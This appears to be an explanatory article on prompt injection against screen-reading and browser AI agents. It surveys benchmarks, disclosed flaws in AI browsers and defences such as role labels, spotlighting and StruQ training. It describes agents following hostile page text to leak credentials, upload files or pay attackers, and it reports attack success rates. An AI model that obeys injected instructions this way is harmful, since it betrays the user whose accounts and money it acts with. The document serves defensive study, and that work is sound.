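# Separating data from commands in AI agents that read screens

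## How an agent reads a screen and turns it into actions

A screen-reading agent is an AI system that takes screenshots of a computer or browser and responds by clicking, typing and navigating. The user gives it a task in ordinary language, such as filling in a form or planning a trip, and the agent uses the same windows and web pages a person would. Anthropic released this ability for its Claude models in October 2024, Perplexity announced its AI browser Comet in July 2025, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas in October 2025 (Vardanyan, *Building Browser Agents*, 2025).

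An agent that reads the screen needs no special connection to the software it operates, which makes it useful for old or closed systems. But the screen can also show text from people other than the user. A single web page may contain text from the site's owner, advertisers and strangers, and the agent reads all of it while deciding what to do next. The problem of getting the agent to treat that text only as information, and never as commands, is a new form of an old one in computer security.

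### One cycle of the agent

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel room in Lisbon for two nights, at no more than €150 a night. The hotel's page has photographs, a table of prices, a booking form and guest reviews, one of which contains a sentence addressed to AI assistants.

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, chooses the agent's actions, and an ordinary program carries them out on a computer. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers, describes the exchange between them. The program first sends the model the user's request and a list of available actions, usually with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever operates the agent. Anthropic's current list has 17 actions, including taking a screenshot, left-clicking, typing and zooming in. The model requests a screenshot, and the program takes one and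 sends it back. The model then writes a short structured request for the next action, such as a left click 512 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 742 from the top. The program performs the click, captures the screen again and returns the new image. The cycle repeats without further input from the user until the model replies in plain text, for example to report that it has booked a hotel room.

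One reply from the model can contain several actions, such as clicking a date field, typing a date and taking a new screenshot. Since a single reply may complete a whole operation, Anthropic advises developers who want a person to approve consequential actions to put the check before each action. Google and OpenAI document the same loop for their own computer-use models. For GPT-6 Astra, however, OpenAI recommends that the model write short programs to operate the interface, and these can contain their own loops and conditions.

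Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, write the cycle as a formula:

*aₜ = π(p, hₜ, xₜ)*

Here *p* is the system prompt plus the user's instruction, *hₜ* the history of earlier screenshots and actions, *xₜ* the current screenshot, *π* the model and *aₜ* the next action. The user's instruction and the hotel's page are inputs to the same function, and nothing in the formula prevents the page from determining the action. Each screenshot also becomes part of the history at the next step, so the review can keep influencing the agent after it has scrolled out of view.

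### How a picture joins the prompt

A language model works on tokens, small units of input that it represents as vectors (lists of numbers). For text, a token is a word or a piece of a word. For images, the model usually cuts the picture into a grid of small squares called patches. It puts the colour values of each patch into a list and multiplies that list by a matrix learned in training to get a vector. It also adds a signal for the patch's position, because otherwise it could not tell the top left of the screen from the bottom right.

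Anthropic's *Vision* guide says that Claude's patches measure 28 by 28 pixels and that each counts as one token, so an image uses ⌈width/28⌉ × ⌈height/28⌉ tokens, with both fractions rounded up. A full-HD screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels becomes 69 by 39 patches, or 2,691 tokens, on models that don't shrink it first. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* also uses patches, and divides a 1024 by 1024 image into 32 rows of 32.

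The model processes these vectors in one sequence with the vectors for the system prompt and the user's request. At every layer, it updates its representation of each token by drawing on other tokens in the sequence. This lets the phrase "no more than €150" direct the model's attention to the price table, and the same computation lets a sentence in a review affect the next click.

Nothing in a screenshot's pixels records who wrote the content. Once the browser has drawn the page, the hotel's prices, an advertisement and the guest's review are all coloured dots in one rectangle. Typeface, borders and position offer clues, but a stranger who controls part of the page can imitate them. Image metadata doesn't help either. Anthropic says Claude receives none, and even if it did, the metadata would identify the agent's own program, which made the screenshot, rather than the guest.

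The surrounding software can distinguish a screenshot from the user's instructions. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, web content reaches Claude as the result of a tool call, and developers can train a model to be wary of anything that arrives this way. But the tool-result label applies to the whole screenshot, so it doesn't separate the date field from the review. The label is also only one of many inputs that influence what the model does. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, attributes the basic weakness to trusted and untrusted material entering the model as a single stream of tokens.

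### Reading the page's code instead

An agent in a browser can also read the page through two trees that the browser keeps. The Document Object Model (DOM) contains everything on the page, and the browser uses it to draw the picture. The accessibility tree is a smaller version for screen readers that lists buttons, fields and headings with their labels. In Vardanyan's example, a form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)" took more than 100 lines of page code but two entries in the accessibility tree. Models that work from screenshots often click the wrong date in the pop-up calendars common on booking sites, where each date may be only 24 pixels wide.

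For security, the more important difference is that the screenshot and the page's code each contain text that the other lacks. The code can include parts of the page below the visible area, so an agent that reads it may find a button that a screenshot-based agent would have to scroll to see, as *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out. The code can also include text that never appears on the screen, so a user watching the agent work would not see it. An agent that relies on the DOM alone, however, may miss what is in images and advertisements, according to *Mind the Web* (2025). Anthropic's *Browser use tool* guide adds embedded video, interfaces that a page draws on a blank canvas, and frames loaded from other sites.

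Even a number can differ between the displayed page and its code. Some sites store digits as obscure characters that only the site's own font draws as digits, so a person sees a price while the code contains gibberish. *WebFovea* (2026), which describes an agent for live websites, reports a page where this affected only 3.5% of a line, but the affected part was the value the agent needed.

Many agents now use both views. This makes them more capable, but *Mind the Web* notes that it also gives an attacker more places to put text. An agent also can't always tell from the code who wrote what. The code may show that an advertisement comes from another company's address, but the guest's review is normally part of the hotel site's code and comes from the same address. Anthropic tells developers to treat everything from a page as untrusted input, whichever way the agent reads it.

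### Prompt injection and in-band signalling

Prompt injection is third-party content that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user or operator. The sentence in the hotel review is an attempted prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) compares the technique to phishing, in which fraudulent emails trick people into giving away passwords.

Prompt injection is possible because of in-band signalling, which means sending control commands over the same channel as the content they control. Older telephone networks sent switching tones over the same line as the caller's voice, so people could make the tones themselves with devices called blue boxes. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) groups prompt injection with that weakness and two later ones: SQL injection, where text typed into a web form ends up as a command to a database,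 and buffer overflows, where overlong data turns into computer instructions.

Prompt injection does resemble SQL injection, but the resemblance can mislead people about how to fix it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls the comparison dangerous. A database engine handles commands and stored values differently, so programmers could build a fix that keeps the two separate. Inside a language model there is "only ever 'next token'", and David C concludes that a complete fix of the same kind may never come. This conclusion applies only to the model itself, not to what designers could achieve by building other software around it.

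### Three questions about the hotel

"Can the review hijack the agent?" runs together several things that can go wrong separately.

Control flow is which actions the agent takes, in what order and under what conditions. If the agent is looking for a room and a review makes it open the user's email instead, the review has taken over the control flow.

Data flow is how values read from the environment reach the arguments and conditions of those actions. Suppose the user wants the agent to take three steps: find a room, compare its price with the limit, and book it. If text from the review leads the agent to record the wrong price, the comparison comes out wrong and the user pays €240 a night, even though the agent kept to those steps.

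An agent's authority is the set of accounts, files, sites and tools it can use. An agent in a fresh browser with no saved passwords cannot forward the user's email, even if a review on the screen completely deceives it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to lie, so its software caps the refunds.

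A defence may address only one of these questions. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built an agent whose planner fixes all the steps before the agent looks at the screen. This protects control flow, but their tests showed that false readings of the screen could still send the agent down the wrong branch of its plan.

Control and data are harder to separate on a screen than in other software. A command such as "send email" has a clear meaning before the recipient, subject and body are filled in. The meaning of a click at a pair of coordinates depends on what lies under the pointer. It could log the user in, delete a file or open a hostile site. The coordinates are data, but they also determine what the action is. A rule such as "never send money to a new recipient" is therefore easy to attach to a payment command but hard to attach to a click.

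### Why the agent cannot ignore the screen

An agent told to obey the user and disregard every instruction on a page could not complete a booking form, because the form consists largely of instructions. The agent has to enter the arrival date in a certain format, tick the box accepting the terms, and go back to add a phone number if an error message shows that it left one out. Current agents work out each step from the latest state of the screen, as Foerster and colleagues stress, because they cannot know in advance what a page will require.

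Sometimes the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document. If the user says "Set up the printer by following the manual on this site", whoever wrote the manual chooses the steps. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares this to a web page that loads code from elsewhere while it runs. Browsers allow that, but they can check which address the code came from and limit what it can do. According to the paper, agents have no reliable version of either safeguard.

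An agent cannot tell safe text from hostile text by its grammar. A request for a card number is appropriate on the hotel's payment form but alarming in a guest review, even if the wording is identical. The agent shouldn't ignore the review altogether, because a user who wants a quiet room would like it to notice that three guests complained about street noise. The review should influence which hotel the agent picks, but not whether it opens the user's email. Applying that rule requires information about who wrote each piece of text and what the user meant it to be used for, neither of which the screenshot provides.

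### Guarantees and failure rates

Claims about a defence can be guarantees or measured failure rates. A guarantee means that a certain thing will not happen, whatever the attacker writes, provided that some stated assumptions hold. Parameterised queries give databases a guarantee of this kind. The programmer fixes the command and passes the user's text separately, so the engine can never interpret that text as a command, as David C notes. Testers measure a failure rate by trying a set of attacks and counting how many succeed.

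An attack success rate measured in a test applies only to the attacks in that test, even when the rate is zero. Anthropic retired one of its browser tests because none of the attacks in it still worked against its newest models, including Claude Opus 5. In a replacement test with stronger attacks, 3.8% of those that reached Opus 5 succeeded before Anthropic added further safeguards. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure should do better.

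A guarantee holds only for the property it specifies, and only if someone has stated that property correctly. For example, a program that provably blocks any booking above €150 will still let the agent book the wrong week. Even guarantees this narrow are hard to get for language models. OpenAI has admitted that deterministic guarantees against prompt injection are "challenging", according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

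The acceptable failure rate depends on the agent's authority. If the hotel agent has a prepaid card with €300 on it and no other accounts, the user cannot lose more than €300 through the card, even if the agent follows the instructions in the review every time. Vardanyan, who founded a company that runs a browser agent, considers even a 1% failure rate unacceptable for an agent with full access to someone's bank account, email and work systems.

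## What independent tests and incidents show

Researchers were testing screen-reading agents against hostile content within weeks of Anthropic's release of computer use in October 2024. Since then, academic groups have measured how often these attacks succeed on copies of real websites, and security companies have reported flaws in publicly available browsers. The published success rates are hard to compare because some testers count a single click as a success, while others count only attacks that the agent completes.

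### From a stray click to a completed attack

In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) counted how often agents clicked on pop-ups that an experienced person would probably ignore. They added the pop-ups to 50 easy desktop tasks from OSWorld and 72 easy web tasks from VisualWebArena, two widely used test sets for agents. They tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some agents saw only screenshots, while others also received the accessibility tree and a screenshot with numbered labels on the buttons.

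The testers defined the attack success rate as the share of steps with a pop-up showing on which the agent clicked it. The rate averaged 86% across the models and settings, and 93% for agents that had only screenshots. The words on the pop-ups mattered far more than the boxes. Agents clicked blank pop-ups on fewer than 4% of steps.

The 86% figure applies to an attacker who knows what the user has asked the agent to do. A stranger buying an advertisement would rarely know that. When the attacker had to guess the request from what else was on the screen, the rate fell from 93% to 54% for a screenshot agent running GPT-4 Turbo, and from 62% to 8% for a GPT-4o agent on the web tasks. Even without pop-ups, the screenshot agents finished only 6% to 22% of the desktop tasks, although Zhang and colleagues had picked easy ones. Clicks on the pop-ups had no consequences, because the testers' software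 discarded them and let the task continue.

In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) looked at what happens after the first wrong step. Their benchmark simulates Reddit and GitLab, a site where programmers manage software projects, and puts the hostile text in posts like those ordinary users write. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), it has 21 attacker goals, 12 on GitLab and 9 on Reddit. Pairing each goal with two harmless user tasks and two attack formats gives the 84 scenarios that *Heads of Security* (2026) lists.

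WASP has two success rates. As *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) explains, the intermediate rate counts every scenario in which the agent turns to the attacker's task at any point, and the end-to-end rate counts only those in which it finishes that task. Attacks partially succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often got stuck before reaching the attacker's goal. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence". (Their 86% has nothing to do with the 86% in the pop-up study. It is a maximum over scenarios, whereas Zhang and colleagues averaged over steps.)

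An agent's incompetence is a poor defence against attacks, since developers are working hard to make agents more capable. If an agent gets better at operating websites but no better at recognising attacks, it will complete more of the attacks it begins to carry out.

### Eight agents on imitation websites

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes between starting an attack and finishing it. The benchmark, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, has 306 cases on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. In one case, the user asks for the cheapest hotel in New York, and the page contains a hostile instruction to upload one of the user's private files. In 55% of the cases, the attacker wants the agent to both leak information and do damage, such as deleting a file. The attacker doesn't know the user's request or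 how the agent works.

Of the 306 cases, 219 are for agents with full access to a computer, including its files and command line. Cao and colleagues ran these on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using Anthropic's computer-use software. They ran the other 87, which need only a browser and a Google Drive account, on six models in an open-source framework called Browser Use.

Three language models then read the log of each run and voted on whether the attack was attempted and whether it was completed. An attack counted as attempted if the agent took any action towards the attacker's task, and as completed if the agent carried out every necessary step. In a check of 100 logs, the majority vote matched human judgement 98% of the time on attempts and 95% on completions. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each agent completed, averaged over three runs.

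| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC News | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, full access | 31.7 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 46.2 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, full access | 4.4 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 51.3 | 44.9 |
| GPT-5, browser | 96.5 | 84.2 | 96.5 | 76.7 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o, browser | 87.7 | 84.2 | 49.1 | 60.0 | 40.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser | 100.0 | 98.3 | 96.5 | 16.7 | 36.7 |
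| Gemini 2.5 Pro, browser | 96.5 | 84.2 | 84.2 | 73.3 | 46.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, browser | 73.7 | 86.0 | 87.7 | 53.3 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, browser | 79.0 | 75.4 | 82.5 | 70.0 | 41.7 |

The paper's headline figures are each the worst result on a single site. The figure of up to 51% for agents with full access comes from 13 Messenger cases, and the figure of up to 100% for browser agents comes from 19 Amazon cases, with each case run three times.

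These results give some support to the worry about incompetence. On the imitation BBC site, GPT-4o attempted 95% of the attacks but completed only about half, while the newer GPT-5 attempted all of them and completed nearly all. Cao and colleagues also tested UI-TARS, a small model trained to operate screens. It attempted 79% of the Amazon attacks but completed none, because it kept misclicking and hallucinating buttons.

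In the table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 32% of the Amazon attacks with Anthropic's software and 100% with Browser Use. Cao and colleagues attribute the lower rate to a defensive layer that Anthropic adds around the model. That may be right, but the two versions were tested on different cases and read the pages differently, and on Messenger the version with Anthropic's software completed a larger share of the attacks.

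The browser results also don't isolate the effect of screenshots, because the hostile text in VPI-Bench appears both on the screen and in the page's code, and the browser agents could use both. Only the two agents with full access relied on screenshots, so the evidence about screenshots is in the first two rows, where the rates range from 0% to 51%. Cao and colleagues review laboratory tests in which several other research groups misled agents with altered images that contained no readable text.

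Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 97% of the attacks in emails when the user asked it to reply to them, but only 17% when the user asked just for a summary. Cao and colleagues think that a hostile request to send something looks more plausible to an agent whose task already involves sending messages. The agents also recognised attacks least often in email. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised about two thirds of the attacks on the imitation Booking.com and BBC sites, but both Claude models with full access recognised fewer than 16% of those in email. People routinely use email to ask others to do things, so a hostile request stands out less there than in a pop-up on a news site.

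### Warning the agent

The easiest defence for an operator is to add a warning to the system prompt. Cao and colleagues tested one that described prompt injection and told the agent to disobey anything on the screen that didn't fit the user's intent. They tried it on four of their agents across all five sites. Success rates fell for some combinations of agent and site and rose for others, and overall the warning had no significant effect.

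Zhang and colleagues had found much the same with pop-ups. A plain instruction to ignore them left GPT-4 Turbo's rate on screenshots at 96%, slightly above the 93% without it. A more specific warning, which also covered instructions to click, lowered the rate to 52%. But it did almost nothing for the GPT-4o agent on web tasks. The warning could also make an agent ignore instructions it needs, such as those on a booking form.

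Repeating the warning at every step worked better. But after Zhang and colleagues slightly changed the attack, the agent still clicked a pop-up in 10% of the steps where one was showing, and at least once in 44% of the tasks. The per-task rate matters more to users because a single click can be enough to open a hostile site.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the agents couldn't tell pop-ups from the rest of the screen. If so, the agents can't follow a command to ignore them. A warning is also just another input to the model, so it can't block the hostile text.

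### Flaws in released browsers

Commercial browsers have shown the same weakness. In October 2025, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib of the browser company Brave, described a flaw in Perplexity's Comet browser. Users could take a screenshot of a page and ask Comet's assistant about it. If the image contained instructions in text too faint for a person to notice, the assistant could follow them and use its browser tools on the attacker's behalf. The instructions arrived as pixels, but Chaikin and Sahib could not tell whether Comet first converted the image to text, because its code is not public.

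They also found a flaw in a browser called Fellou, this time using visible text on the page. A user only had to ask Fellou to go to a site for the browser to send the site's content to its language model along with the request.

Chaikin and Sahib demonstrated both attacks themselves and reported no victims. Brave notified Fellou's makers in August and Perplexity on 1 October, then published its findings on 21 October without recording a reply from either company. It withheld a third flaw, in Opera Neon, at Opera's request and released the details later.

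The consequences could be serious because the agent acts with the user's logins. Browsers normally enforce the same-origin policy, which stops code on one site from reading the user's data on another. Chaikin and Sahib point out that this policy doesn't help when an agent signed in to both sites carries the data across. In January 2026 the security company Trail of Bits exploited weak isolation in several AI browsers, with results ranging from false information to leaks between sites. Its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) compares the attacks to cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery, older techniques that misuse the trust between a website and a user's browser.

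In June 2026 the security firm LayerX published a test of six products: ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. The user asked each agent to win a game on a web page, and the game led the agent to act as though normal rules no longer applied. All six copied login credentials from an account the user was signed in to and handed them over. The credentials were in a dummy file. The instructions were visible on the page, but LayerX does not specify whether each agent read them as pixels or as page text.

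This was a harder case than an instruction in a guest review. The user had asked the agent to play, so following the page's instructions was part of the task, as with a printer manual. But the user had not asked it to visit a private account. An agent could have treated the game's rules as legitimate and still refused that step.

LayerX notified the makers between October 2025 and January 2026. It says OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, Perplexity closed the report without acting on it, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma did not answer. It also says Anthropic attempted a fix, but the fix failed.

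### Hostile pages on the open web

Around the start of July 2026, the security company Zscaler described two campaigns in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. Both used web pages that strangers, rather than researchers, had written for AI agents. In the first, a site posing as software documentation contained instructions to buy a licence key for about $3. In the second, a site imitating the cryptocurrency service DeBank contained text meant to make AI systems recommend the site as the real DeBank.

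In both campaigns, the instructions for agents were in the page's code, where human visitors would not see them. An agent working only from screenshots would have missed them too, but it would still have been at some risk from the first site because the page also visibly asked human visitors for payment.

Nothing suggests that an agent paid. The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that no payment matched the small sum the site requested. Amit Banker, a research director at Zscaler, suspects that the attackers kept the price low to stay within agents' spending limits. A spending cap, like the €300 prepaid card in the hotel example, limits such a loss but does not prevent it.

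To find out what could have happened, Zscaler built an agent with a web browser and a payment tool, set no spending limit, and ran it in a closed environment with 26 language models. Four of them paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the 26 was fooled by the fake DeBank site when it also had the official site. Without the official site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it came alongside other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it came alone. Zscaler mentions no response from the companies that make these models.

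Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, has also collected hostile pages from the open web. Unit 42 begins its report by asking AI agents to treat the examples as educational and not to follow the commands in them. This is a sensible request, although an agent that complies with it is taking instructions from a web page.

### Attacks through browser extensions

Some newer attacks on browser agents do not depend on what the agent sees. In May 2026 CyberScoop covered an earlier LayerX report that another browser extension could feed instructions to Claude's Chrome extension. Anthropic replied within a day that it already knew of the underlying flaw, and on 6 May it added approval steps for sensitive actions. LayerX called this a partial fix and said it could still take over the agent in some situations. In July *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported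 that four research teams had broken AI agents in ten days. Their targets included Claude for Chrome and an agent's stored memory.

In September Gal Weizman of Forever Security disclosed BragJack, an attack in which one malicious browser extension takes over Claude in Chrome or the AI assistant in Chrome, Edge, Comet or Opera Neon. Trent (2026) reports in *Security Check-in Quick Hits* that Weizman's demonstrations included reading local files and sending out a summary of the user's emails. BragJack was a proof of concept, and it works only if the user has already installed the malicious extension. Google and Microsoft released patches, and other makers paid Weizman bounties.

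In BragJack, the extension gave the agent a complete set of instructions as if they came from the user, without putting them in pixels or page text. Ignoring every instruction on the screen would not stop a model from following them, so a browser also has to protect the channel that carries the user's commands.

### How far the results carry

Most of the models in the academic tests date from 2024 and 2025. The newest model in the pop-up study is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the newest in VPI-Bench is GPT-5. Companies have since trained their models against prompt injection, and Anthropic's figure of 3.8% for Claude Opus 5 is far below any browser agent's in VPI-Bench. But Anthropic used different attacks and counted differently, so the gap does not measure how much agents have improved.

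The tests are also staged, which can make the risk look larger or smaller than it is. Cao and colleagues assume that nobody is watching the agent, but acknowledge that a real user might see the hostile message and step in. The attacker in the pop-up study's main result knows more than most attackers would. WASP, by contrast, may understate the risk because its attacks are fixed in advance. *ceLLMate* (2025), which presents a defence for browser agents, argues that such static attacks are no longer much of a challenge for newer models. WASP also does not test agents against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and revises the attack after each failure.

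An agent can also have a low attack success rate because it is useless. One that refuses to use any web page is immune to every attack in these benchmarks. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) therefore recommends that anyone making a security claim also report how well the agent does its ordinary work, the model version, the agent's permissions and exactly which inputs it trusts.

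The reports from Brave, LayerX and Zscaler identify no real-world case in which someone lost money or data because an agent followed instructions on a page. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is weak evidence that such losses have never happened, since a user who leaves an agent to work alone may not notice a small payment or a copied file.

The companies that publish these findings also gain from public concern about them. Brave makes a rival browser and was planning its own AI browsing features. Zscaler's report ends with the detection name its products use for the hostile pages, and LayerX sells protection for AI browsers. OpenAI's fix suggests that the flaw LayerX found in Atlas was real. But LayerX doesn't say how many times it ran each agent, so its six-out-of-six result doesn't show how often each agent fails. The claim that Anthropic's patch failed also relies on LayerX's account,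 including in the news coverage by Mascellino (2026), *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, and Horne (2026), *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*.

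## Giving commands their own channel, in telephone networks and in models

Telephone companies stopped blue-box fraud by moving their control signals to a channel callers could not reach. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) takes this as a pattern for language models. It says that once the telephone network had separated control from speech, no data could pass for a command, "no matter how cleverly chosen". Researchers have since tried to give instructions their own channel inside a model, using labels, special training and changes to how the model represents words. These methods often lower attack success rates, sometimes by a lot, but none separates instructions from data as completely as the telephone network separated control from speech.

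### Tones on the trunk line

A local telephone exchange detected that a customer had picked up the phone when the voltage on the line dropped, and a rotary dial sent a number as a series of interruptions in the current. These signals did not survive long distances, because the capacitance of a long wire smooths out rapid changes in voltage. Operators therefore connected long-distance calls by hand until AT&T began to automate the work in the 1940s. AT&T signaled with audible tones, since the trunk lines between cities already carried sounds in the range of the human voice.

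The exchanges at both ends of an idle trunk line played a 2,600-hertz tone to show that the line was free. To place a call, an exchange looked for a line with the tone on it, stopped its own tone, and sent each digit of the number as a pair of tones. When the caller hung up, that exchange started the 2,600-hertz tone again, and the exchange at the far end disconnected the call.

The far exchange responded to a tone in the same way whether it came from another exchange or from a caller. If someone dialled a free number and then played 2,600 hertz into the handset, the far exchange dropped the call and waited for a new one. The caller's own exchange still registered a call to the free number. The caller could then play the tones for a different number and talk without paying. Some people discovered the effect by accident when they whistled during a call and cut themselves off. In the 1960s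 a toy whistle from a box of Cap'n Crunch cereal happened to produce that tone, and blue boxes produced the full set of signalling tones.

The designers had anticipated that music and speech could trigger the detector by accident, since both can contain sound at 2,600 hertz. The detector therefore compared the tone's strength with that of the rest of the voice band and responded only if the tone dominated. This worked well for ordinary conversation, which seldom contains a pure tone, but it did not prevent someone from triggering the detector by making a pure tone on purpose.

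AT&T seized its first blue box in about 1962. The company could spot the boxes by their timing, because exchanges sent a ten-digit number in about a second and a half and a person pressing buttons took longer. Some builders responded with boxes that stored numbers and replayed them at machine speed. Legal action also had limited effect. John Draper, nicknamed "Captain Crunch" after the whistle, received probation for toll fraud in 1972. That same year, police and telephone company officials pulled an issue of *Ramparts* from newsstands because it contained plans for a related device, but another magazine printed a blue-box schematic three years later. Bell's technical journal had published the frequencies in 1960, and the company could not change them without changing equipment across the network.

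### A separate network for commands

The lasting fix was common-channel signalling, in which exchanges send commands to each other as digital messages over separate data links. A caller's whistle still travels down the voice line, but no control equipment monitors that line for it. AT&T began introducing the system in 1976, and an international standard, Signalling System No. 7 (SS7), followed in 1980.

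The changeover was slow because an old trunk line stayed vulnerable until the exchanges at both ends had the new equipment. In North America, blue boxes were mostly useless by the 1980s. In Europe, people who traded pirated software were still generating the tones on home computers in the early 1990s, about thirty years after AT&T seized its first box.

SS7 had a different weakness, which was that it generally accepted a message without proof that the sender was entitled to send it. Its designers assumed that anyone connected to the signalling network was a telephone company acting in good faith, which was reasonable when the members were a small number of established carriers, many of them national monopolies. Deregulation and mobile roaming later brought in many more companies. In 2014 security researchers in Germany showed that someone with SS7 access could locate mobile phones and intercept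 calls and text messages. In 2017 thieves used such access to intercept the codes that German banks texted to customers, and emptied the customers' accounts.

The thieves did not need to imitate a tone. Speech and commands were still separate, but the command network did not check who was using it. BragJack exploited a similar gap, since the AI agents accepted a malicious extension's instructions as the user's.

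### Labels within one stream

The simplest way to mark instructions in a language model is to label each message with a role, such as "system", "user" or "tool". A program that calls a chat model supplies a list of these messages. A software library then joins them into one sequence and inserts reserved tokens that show where each message starts and what role it has. OpenAI's ChatML format is an early example.

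If the library is well written, nobody can forge these labels from inside a message. When a web page contains text that looks like a reserved token, the library encodes it as ordinary text. The library can guarantee this, much as a telephone company can guarantee that a voice line doesn't connect to its signalling equipment. But *Meta-SecAlign* points out that the model may still respond to an imitation label as if it were genuine. The library can't prevent this, because the model's behaviour depends on what it learned in training.

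Another technique, spotlighting, marks the untrusted text itself. A developer can put special markers around the text, replace every space in it with an unusual character, or encode the whole passage. The developer explains the mark in the system prompt. Replacing the spaces marks the text between every pair of words, so the model doesn't have to rely on a label from several pages earlier.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls delimiters, role labels and written warnings useful engineering practices but not a "hard security boundary". That seems right, since all three are just more input to the model.

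### A score for separation

In 2024 there was no agreed way to measure how well a model kept instructions and data apart. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, proposed one. They treat a model *g* as a function with two inputs, an instruction *s* and some data *d*. They then add a short extra request *x*, called a probe, to one input or the other, and compare the results:

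*sep(g) = E[D(g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d))]*

*D* measures how much two distributions of possible answers differ, and *E* is the average over many combinations of instruction, data and probe. A model that joined its two inputs would give much the same answers wherever the probe was, so it would score zero. A model that never carried out requests in its data would normally score high.

Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because a model has too many possible answers. Zverev and colleagues therefore use probes with a one-word answer, called a witness, that is unlikely to appear unless the model answers the probe. For example, they ask a model to judge whether a passage about a product launch is positive or negative, and add a question about what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has almost certainly answered the question.

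The practical version of the score is calculated only from probes whose witness appears when the probe is in the instruction. It is the percentage of these probes whose witness does not appear when the probe is in the data instead. Suppose the witness appears for 80 of 100 probes in the instruction, and for 60 of those 80 in the data. The separation score is 20/80, or 25%. The utility score, the percentage of all probes whose witness appears when the probe is in the instruction, is 80%.

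Zverev and colleagues built a test set called SEP, with 9,160 cases, and ran it on nine models. They put the instruction in the system prompt and the data in the user's message. This puts the models at a slight disadvantage, since developers train them to respond to users, so the researchers also tried three remedies: choosing the best of several written explanations of which part was data, using an algorithm to search for a helpful string of tokens, and fine-tuning (further training). The table gives average scores for the seven open models and separate scores for GPT-4, on which they could try only the first remedy.

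| Remedy | Separation, open models (%) | Utility, open models (%) | Separation, GPT-4 (%) | Utility, GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | 67.8 | 20.8 | 83.3 |
| Written explanation | 52.6 | 62.3 | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Optimised string | 44.7 | 69.9 | – | – |
| Fine-tuning | 95.5 | 50.0 | – | – |

Fine-tuning separated instructions from data best, but it made the models worse at following legitimate instructions. Llama 2's utility fell from 83.3% to 16.5%. The written explanation worked very well for GPT-4, although it had helped generate the test cases, which may have given it an advantage. Even with the explanation, GPT-4 answered hundreds of probes it should have treated as data.

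Larger and newer models did not separate data from commands any better. With no remedy applied, GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-3.5, and Llama 3 lower than Llama 2. Zverev and colleagues suspect that weaker models ignore the probe because they struggle to do two tasks at once. This resembles the "security by incompetence" that Evtimov and colleagues found in web agents.

The models are old, but later researchers still use the test. It has two drawbacks for judging security. The probes are harmless questions not adapted to the model, so a high score is more like the telephone detector's success with ordinary conversation than a success against blue boxes. Searching for the witness word can also produce false alarms. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) checked 1,024 answers by hand and found 67 that the search had wrongly counted as successful attacks, often because the witness was inside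 another word, as "cat" is inside "indicate".

### Training a model to respect the label

*StruQ* combines a protected label with training. A developer supplies the instruction and the data as two separate inputs, as with a database's prepared statements. An ordinary program called the front end places reserved tokens between them and removes anything in the data that could disrupt the format. Chen, Piet and colleagues trained Llama and Mistral models on examples that included extra instructions in the data, where the correct answers responded only to the developer's instruction.

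Hand-written attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time against the trained models, but automated attacks succeeded more often. One method, in which a language model repeatedly revises the attack, succeeded 9% of the time against Llama, down from 97% without the defence. Another, which uses the model's internal gradients to find effective strings, succeeded 58% of the time, also down from 97%. The front end can guarantee that the real separator never appears in the data, but how the model treats text after the separator depends on its training, and the evidence for that consists only of measured failure rates.

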